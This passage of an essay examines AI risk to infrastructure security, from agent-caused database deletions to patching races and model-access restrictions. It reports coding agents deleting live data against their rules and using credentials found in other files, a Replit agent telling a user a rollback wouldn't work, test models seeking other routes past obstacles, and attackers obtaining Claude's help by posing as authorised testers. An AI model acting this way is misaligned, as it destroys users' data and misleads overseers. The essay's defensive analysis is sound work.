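The next morning, a Saturday, people came to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, starting from a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware confirms, so the harm was mainly the disruption and the emergency work.

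A conventional script with the same login could have deleted the database just as quickly. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that its system treated the request like one from any automated job. The weaknesses were familiar, too. The login had far more power than its purpose required, nothing asked for confirmation, and the backups were in the same place as the data. (Crane says that Railway offered no narrower logins. Abdelwahab says it did, but admits that the choice wasn't obvious.)

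A script with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but almost certainly wouldn't have. An ordinary script would have responded to the login problem by stopping with an error message. It is hard to see why anyone would have written one that searched other files for a login and deleted a storage volume instead.

Railway's precautions reflected this difference. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that people could undo a mistake, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. This may have been acceptable when programs did only what their authors had decided in advance. Railway has since extended the delay to programs.

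The agent's rules also prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* concludes that such written rules don't work as enforceable limits. Crane quotes a "confession" in which the agent lists the rules it broke, but this is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation that is false. In 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database and told the user that a rollback wouldn't work, but he then recovered the data himself, Fortune (2025) reports.

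The other case is less clear because Amazon disputes the reported cause. In December 2025, an Amazon service that customers use to track their cloud spending went down. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, citing a Financial Times report with four unnamed sources, says the interruption lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times said Kiro had decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working in.

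In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon blames the interruption on a misconfigured role, meaning wrongly set access permissions, and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer asked about it.

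A script could more plausibly have caused this outage than the one at PocketOS, since engineers do write scripts that delete and rebuild an environment. Amazon's explanation is therefore reasonable, but it establishes only that a person or a script *could* have done the damage, which is premise 2 of the existing-vulnerabilities argument on a small scale. Amazon, which sells Kiro, doesn't address whether an engineer would have chosen to delete a live environment. It responded to the outage by requiring a second person's review before anyone gets access to live systems, which should help whether a person, a script or an AI makes the mistake.

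Neither case involved physical equipment, so they are imperfect evidence about water plants. That difference isn't entirely reassuring, because Railway could restore a deleted database, but nobody can remove a chemical from water that people have already drunk.

### What CISA and its partners ask of operators

The December 2025 guidance from nine agencies sets out four principles: understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in OT, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. Before buying anything, operators should ask whether an established technology would do the job. For the utility, a formula that links cloudiness to dose might be good enough.

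If the utility still wants AI, CISA suggests using the contract to make the supplier disclose which AI features are in the product and where the models run. The utility should be able to switch those features off, and it should ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. It should begin testing on equipment that isn't supplying anyone.

Once the AI is running, the utility should record its inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from those of human users and other machines, so that it can later tell whether the operator or the AI changed the dose. Staff should learn to check the AI against other sensors or what they see and hear themselves. The utility should also decide in advance how poor the results must be before it returns to conventional control.

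The agencies mention prompt injection only briefly and offer no specific fix. But the one-way data link they recommend would limit what an injected instruction could do. A model that receives data through the link can recommend a dose of 300 but can't set it. The link works very well for a model that only gives advice, but it rules out direct control.

The guidance doesn't forbid direct control, but it recommends keeping a human in the loop, and Hwaseong's dosing runs with minimal human involvement. South Korea didn't help write the guidance, which is voluntary even in the countries that did. A small utility with two operators may also struggle to complete the listed audits, reviews and training sessions. Leaving the AI system unconnected would be much less work.

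### "Just don't connect it"

This is a good rule for new AI systems. It closes the openings that an agent's access to the plant creates, and it is easiest to follow before the utility has bought the system and reorganised its shifts around it. People who say the danger lies in the decision to connect are right to that extent.

The rule gives far less protection against an attacker's AI, which can use connections that operators set up for other reasons. In SANS's *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025), 22 per cent of organisations reported an incident in the past year, and unauthorised access from outside accounted for half of the incidents. This access often came through remote maintenance by another company, according to OPSWAT (2025), which sponsored the survey and sells protection for industrial systems. The survey had just over 330 respondents, who may not be typical, but the finding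 fits the Polish attacks, in which the intruders used remote logins.

Booz Allen's laboratory tests give some idea of what AI could do with such a connection. In one test, the models went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the industrial control zone in a little over 16 minutes, InfoCom reports. They reached their goals in all eight scenarios. People had given them the network's boundaries and had to approve every exploit, and Booz Allen sells security services, so the results don't predict what would happen in a real plant. The attacking models belonged to the testers, so a factory that had refused to install any AI would have been no safer from them.

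Operators also have reasons to keep connecting AI to their systems. K-water introduced its system partly to cut costs while water prices were frozen. Computer Weekly reports that chief executives and boards are putting intense pressure on senior managers to adopt AI. The utility keeps the savings from a connection, while its customers bear much of the harm if the water becomes unsafe.

Defenders of the rule can rightly reply that each of these links can be cut or limited, which is the best answer to the claim that connection is inevitable. The firm that services the pumps could have a remote login that works only when the control room switches it on, though this would require a phone call and some waiting. In one of Booz Allen's tests, a local-control setting prevented the models from starting a motor remotely. With that setting, someone has to go to the motor, which may be a two-hour drive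 away. Limits can also fail if another route remains open, and in some tests the models looked for another route when they met an obstacle.

For AI that sets doses, limiting access may sacrifice much less than refusing the system altogether. If the utility had matched K-water's savings and then gave up AI, it would need about 23 per cent more chemicals and 11 per cent more power. If it instead used the system only to recommend doses, with an operator entering each one, it might keep most of those savings. It would lose some of the labour savings and speed, and speed matters most during a storm, when the operator is busiest.

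Whether direct control is worth the risk then depends on how much it raises the chance of contamination, which nobody seems to know. Suppose, with invented figures, that letting the system set doses by itself saves the utility €40,000 a year compared with using it as an adviser, and that a contamination would cost €5 million. If direct control adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of contamination, the expected loss is €50,000 a year and the manager should refuse. If it adds only half a point, the expected loss is €25,000 a year and direct control is worth it. A manager can find the saving in the supplier's quotation, but would have to guess the probability.

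## Whether ordinary defences are enough

The practical half of the existing-vulnerabilities argument, that ordinary defences are enough, could be right even if AI adds a great deal of risk. It holds up well for defences that block access, because their effectiveness doesn't depend on who is attacking.

The table shows where five such defences would interrupt an attack on the water utility.

| Defence | Stage it blocks | Effect at the utility | What it doesn't stop |
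|---|---|---|---|
| Strong logins | Getting in | The bookkeeper's stolen password is useless without a second factor | An exploit for the login software itself |
| Patching | Getting in, moving through the network | The error in the remote-login software is gone | Zero-days, and flaws the maker no longer fixes |
| Network separation | Moving through the network | Nobody can send the pump a command from the office | A remote login that leads straight into the plant |
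| Limited permissions | Moving through the network, causing the effect | The bookkeeper's account can't change the tank's limits | Misuse of an account that needs that power |
| Backups | Causing the effect | Staff can restore bills and controller settings | Theft of data, or an overflow that has already happened |

None of these stops an attacker from finding the utility, though taking the pump controller off the internet makes that much harder.

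A controller on a separate network can't receive a command from the office, whether a person or an agent sent it. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a local-control setting stopped AI models from starting a motor, just as it would have stopped a person. The backups that saved the smaller Polish plant from human attackers would have been just as useful against agents.

The argument is weaker for defences that need somebody to react. In the extortion attack that David Kennedy described, the agents finished in 14 minutes. An analyst who takes an hour to look at an alert can still interrupt a crew that needs a week, but would have been too late here. Detection also depends on intruders behaving oddly. Volt Typhoon may have avoided using stolen logins outside working hours so as not to set off alarms, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, an essay by the software entrepreneur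 Steve Newman. Newman, whose essay predates the current agents, expects AI to get better at passing for an ordinary employee.

### Patching is a race

An installed patch blocks everyone. Until then, the defender is racing the attacker, and the attacker's speed matters.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite 2017 research that put the average time for turning a vulnerability into an exploit at about three weeks. When PHP fixed several flaws on 21 October 2026, attackers were scanning for vulnerable sites and trying exploits within hours, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). The details had leaked two days before the planned announcement, which accounts for some of that speed, so the case is a poor measure of what AI adds, but it does show how little time defenders may get.

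Defenders are much slower. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Newman cites a CISA report on US infrastructure which found that, by the end of the year, owners had not fixed most of the weaknesses the agency detected. CISA often needed a subpoena just to identify the owner.

Figures for operational technology are scarcer. NIST's handbook says operators have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, which gives a minimum time for patching rather than an average. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy writes in POWER magazine that AI can find and exploit a vulnerability within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an incident. He gives no source for either number, and recovering from an attack isn't the same as installing a patch.

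Faster exploits affect some organisations more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company installs patches every 14 days and the utility installs them only during a shutdown every 90 days. A new flaw becomes public on a random day in each one's patch cycle.

| Time attackers need to write an exploit | Careful company's average exposure | Utility's average exposure |
|---|---|---|
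| 21 days | None | 26 days |
| A few hours | 7 days | 45 days |

The utility was already at risk and is now at greater risk. The careful company did nothing wrong, but it has lost a protection that used to be complete. Murphy and Stone similarly conclude that organisations which catch up with today's best defenders will still be too slow.

The race to patch mattered less in October than many people feared. Three weeks after the PHP fix, ITPro found reports of millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. This was partly because the exploit was much harder to use on a real website than in a demonstration. Many owners had also taken their sites offline until they could patch, including London's Metropolitan Police and the Australian agency whose website carried the official advice. The confirmed break-ins mainly involved firewalls whose administration pages were open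 to the internet. Some victims may not have noticed yet, but organisations that had kept such pages off the internet seem to have been fairly safe even if they patched late.

That is good news for the utility, which can't install patches within hours but can take the pump controller off the internet this week, before anyone announces the next flaw. It can also do without remote login until it has installed a patch, as the Metropolitan Police did without a website.

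The number of patches is a separate difficulty. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4 per cent, of the 100,000 vulnerabilities that researchers and companies had disclosed during the year. A utility could ignore nearly all the others if it knew in advance which ones attackers would exploit, but it usually finds out after an attack on somebody else.

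### The outages of November 2026

Defenders who hurry to patch systems may also break something. US officials made this point after a run of failures in mid-November, when Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption". Later explanations of the failures support his claim in one case, but not in the two that got the most attention.

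| Outage | Explanation | Did a rushed patch cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | A defect in a July update, exposed by a shift in traffic while some servers were out of service | No |
| American flights, 13 November | Routine telecommunications maintenance overwhelmed older routers | Apparently not |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in the bank's own hardware | Unclear |
| The National Security Agency's classified network, 17 November | Systems didn't restart as expected after PHP patches | Yes, according to the director of national intelligence |

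CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* gives the explanations for the flights and the NSA, and Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) gives the one for JPMorgan. The NSA itself mentioned only routine maintenance and said its critical work continued. Its outage came almost four weeks after the PHP fix, so even an agency with the NSA's resources was still dealing with an emergency patch at that point.

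The Microsoft case is the clearest evidence against blaming haste. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the company introduced the July update gradually over several weeks, and that the update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they used weaker machines than the ones that later failed. But the update was a fix for something else, so the case does illustrate the danger of changing a working system, even gradually.

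The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) cites a Nextgov report in which two unnamed people said most of the outages appeared to be linked to rapid patching with AI. But a team at CISA compared the week's outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found that they were only "up a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). The week may have been unusual only in how many famous victims there were.

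CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, thought the cause of a failure mattered less than whether essential services could withstand it. He said in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026) that people care about clean water continuing to flow into their homes. A utility that can run its pumps by hand is better off after either a bad patch or an attack, so manual operation is one of the few precautions its manager can justify without taking a view on AI.

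### Why defenders can't automate as freely

Defenders could try to match the speed of attackers' agents by using agents of their own. Alexander Martin reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that this won't work equally well for both sides. Chismon's argument starts from how each side learns whether it has succeeded.

An attacker's exploit either works or it doesn't, and automated tools do well with such a clear signal because they can keep trying until they succeed. Defenders often have no such signal. If nobody breaks into a utility in the month after it adds a firewall rule, the rule may have helped, or nobody may have tried.

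Mistakes also have different consequences for attackers and defenders. A failed attack usually has no further effect, but a defender's mistake can disrupt the live system they are protecting. A bad patch can take down the remote login, and a bad firewall rule can stop the billing. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, which slows the defence down. Chismon adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched repair.

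The NSA outage, two months later, was the kind of accident he had in mind. His argument is probably strongest for operational technology, where a wrong step can stop a pump and there may be no test copy of the plant. But attackers also get less clear feedback from such equipment. An intruder can easily tell whether a login worked, but would find it harder to tell whether a turbine several hundred kilometres away is doing what they intended.

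Chismon recommends that defenders start with low-risk uses of AI and judge each further step by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. At the utility, a model could safely summarise the night's alerts, because an operator can still read the originals. A model that blocks suspicious logins is riskier, since it might lock out the pump engineer during a flood, though staff could reverse the block with a phone call. Letting a model install new software on the pump controllers would rate poorly on nearly all of these criteria.

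The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield, in which agents are meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. But Chismon says that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defence safe enough to deploy, and that organisations should meanwhile keep improving their security in the traditional way.

### Organisations that can't keep up

Traditional security depends on people carrying it out. Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge" for organisations that fail to do this. Such organisations rely on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. In the British survey, only 40 per cent of businesses had adopted two-factor logins, and 19 per cent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. These figures cover businesses in general, not utilities specifically.

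Murphy and Stone don't think these organisations have been foolish. Skilled attackers were scarce and vulnerable companies plentiful, so a company that spent nothing on security would often escape attack. A company also rarely has to pay for the harm that a break-in does to its customers. AI makes each attack cheaper, so spending nothing is now riskier, but they expect most companies to spend more only after an attack has hurt them.

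They build on a result that Garfinkel and Dafoe published in 2019. When both sides invest little in looking for flaws, more investment by both tends to help the attacker, and when both already invest a lot, it tends to help the defender. A simplified calculation shows why. If a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds each with probability *a*, and the defender independently finds and fixes each with probability *d*, then on average:

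flaws the attacker can use = *N* × *a* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find 10 per cent of them. After the defender fixes the ones it found, the attacker has about 9 left to use. If AI raises both shares to 50 per cent, the attacker has 25, even though AI helped both sides equally. At 90 per cent the number falls back to 9, and at 99 per cent it is about 1. So AI could make such a system less safe for some years and then much safer.

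A utility that is slow to install patches never reaches the stage where its situation improves. If attackers find 90 per cent of 100 flaws while the utility has fixed only 10 per cent, attackers have 81 they can use. That number can stay close to 81 even if the software's maker has repaired almost everything, because a flaw counts as fixed only once the utility has installed the patch.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. If both sides search with similar models, they will often find the same flaws, so the attacker will find fewer that the defender has missed. It is too optimistic in another, because programmers keep adding new code, and new flaws with it.

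Organisations that are slow to secure their systems do best when someone else does it for them. Murphy and Stone note that companies running their services on Google's infrastructure benefit from Google's security spending, although many also have software of their own that Google doesn't look after. Newman proposes that professional organisations take over more of the responsibility from individual operators, and that defenders scan the whole internet to find exposed systems before attackers do. The Windows XP update settings of 2004 are a good precedent, because they protected millions of people without any action on their part.

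CISA is the obvious candidate to provide this help in the US, but Mother Jones reports that it has lost over 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, which also proposed cutting its programmes by $700 million.

### When the maker finds the flaw first

The strongest argument for ordinary defences is that AI may remove many flaws before attackers can use them. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a bug in SQLite, a widely used database program, that human reviewers had missed. The developers fixed it before releasing the affected version, so there was no patch for users to install or for attackers to study.

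Chismon's objection largely doesn't apply to developers who look for flaws in unreleased code. They get almost as clear a signal as an attacker does, and their mistakes don't interrupt anyone's water supply. They also have the source code, which attackers often lack. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser now at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Reuters that AI helps attackers but is a more "valuable friend" to defenders.

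By September 2026, patching had reached record levels without a matching rise in attacks. This is consistent with her view, but also with attackers being a few months behind. The PHP case is somewhat better evidence for her view. Researchers working with AI found the flaws in August, the fix followed in October, and very little damage is known to have resulted.

Patching software that people already use has a drawback, because attackers can study each patch to find the flaw it fixes. ITPro quotes a security executive as saying that attackers could start working backwards from the PHP fix as soon as it came out. Companies that install a patch at once are safer, but those that never do may be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw. Older versions of PHP got no official fix, so some owners had to rely on unofficial repairs or replace the software. Simonovich expects this to become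 more common as makers concentrate on current products and drop support for old ones, many of which will be in pump stations.

Defenders may also find it hard to learn from what AI discovers. Rob Karas, who manages security testing at CISA, said his team had asked an AI to attack a web application, and it had gained the ability to run its own code there. Three testers with 60 years of combined experience couldn't work out how, and until they do, they can't be sure they have fixed the right flaw.

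### Guarding the target or restricting the model

All these defences are located at the systems under attack. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most of the effort against misuse should go there, downstream of the AI model. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. It recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

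A second factor at the utility's login works against any model and any human, including those nobody has thought to restrict. It also doesn't require anyone to judge what a user really wants, which is very hard for a model. A program's owner and a thief can make exactly the same request to look for flaws in it, and the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign got Claude's help by claiming to be authorised testers.

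But Narayanan and Kapoor's broader argument also raises a problem for downstream defence. They expect AI to spread slowly wherever errors have serious consequences, because organisations change slowly and regulators insist on caution. That fits the utility, but a criminal has no regulator and can try an exploit on someone else's pump without testing it first. Criminals have habits too and were slow to take up AI, but slow adoption isn't reassuring if caution holds back defenders much more than attackers.

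Developers can instead restrict access to the model, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos to selected organisations. According to Axios, OpenAI decided in September 2026 to give the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra only to a small group of testers. Years earlier, Newman had similarly proposed that a developer whose model is unusually good at finding bugs should first let the makers of widely used software use it privately, and release it only after they have fixed the flaws and users have installed the patches.

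Restricting access to a model is attractive because it takes very few decisions. Securing 50,000 American water systems individually requires action from 50,000 managers, most of whom have other responsibilities, while one company can keep a model away from the attackers of all those systems at once.

A limited release also keeps the model from many defenders. The selected organisations would probably include the biggest software makers but not a utility with two operators, which would have to depend on its suppliers having access. Restricting access also doesn't stop a developer from losing control of its model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so preventing another such attack depends on how developers contain and train their agents, whether or not they sell them.

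Bruce Schneier doubts that a developer could release a model that can't hack. In his July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, he compares the problem to teaching doctors how to treat poisoning without teaching them how to poison. Finding and repairing a flaw takes most of the knowledge needed to exploit one, and he expects models' repairs to bring enormous benefits. His argument about knowledge is persuasive, but developers can still make misuse harder by refusing some requests, watching for suspicious activity and closing accounts. Those measures stop working once people can get the same help from a model they run themselves.

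### How much time a restriction buys

A restriction therefore lasts only until someone releases an equally capable model that anyone can download. Schneier thinks this has more or less happened already, and that small open models, especially when used in groups, are as good as the leading commercial ones. Frenos's results suggest otherwise, at least for planning attacks on industrial sites, where open models were far behind. Axios describes open models as approaching the leaders, which is perhaps the safest description.

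Schneier thinks that requiring commercial models to report malicious prompts to the authorities "could buy us a few months at best", because attackers would switch to models that don't report them. Anyone shut out by a limited release could also switch to another model.

AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can do doubles every 4.7 months, which gives a rough way to convert a difference in ability into time. If a freely available model can handle tasks a quarter as long as a restricted model can, and improves at that rate, it is two doublings behind, so the restriction delays wider access to the restricted model's current ability by about nine months. If it can handle tasks half as long, the delay is less than five months. These ratios are hypothetical, and Mythos exceeded the trend, so the real doubling time may be shorter.

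Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can fix flaws and install the fixes. Fixing the PHP flaws took about two months from discovery, and the utility with quarterly shutdowns might need another three months to install a fix. A nine-month restriction would cover both steps, but one of under five months could end just before the shutdown.

For equipment that will never get a patch, even a nine-month delay helps only if somebody uses the time to take the equipment off the internet or replace it. The manager could have done either without waiting for a restriction. A few months' delay would still help a manager who had already ordered replacement controllers.
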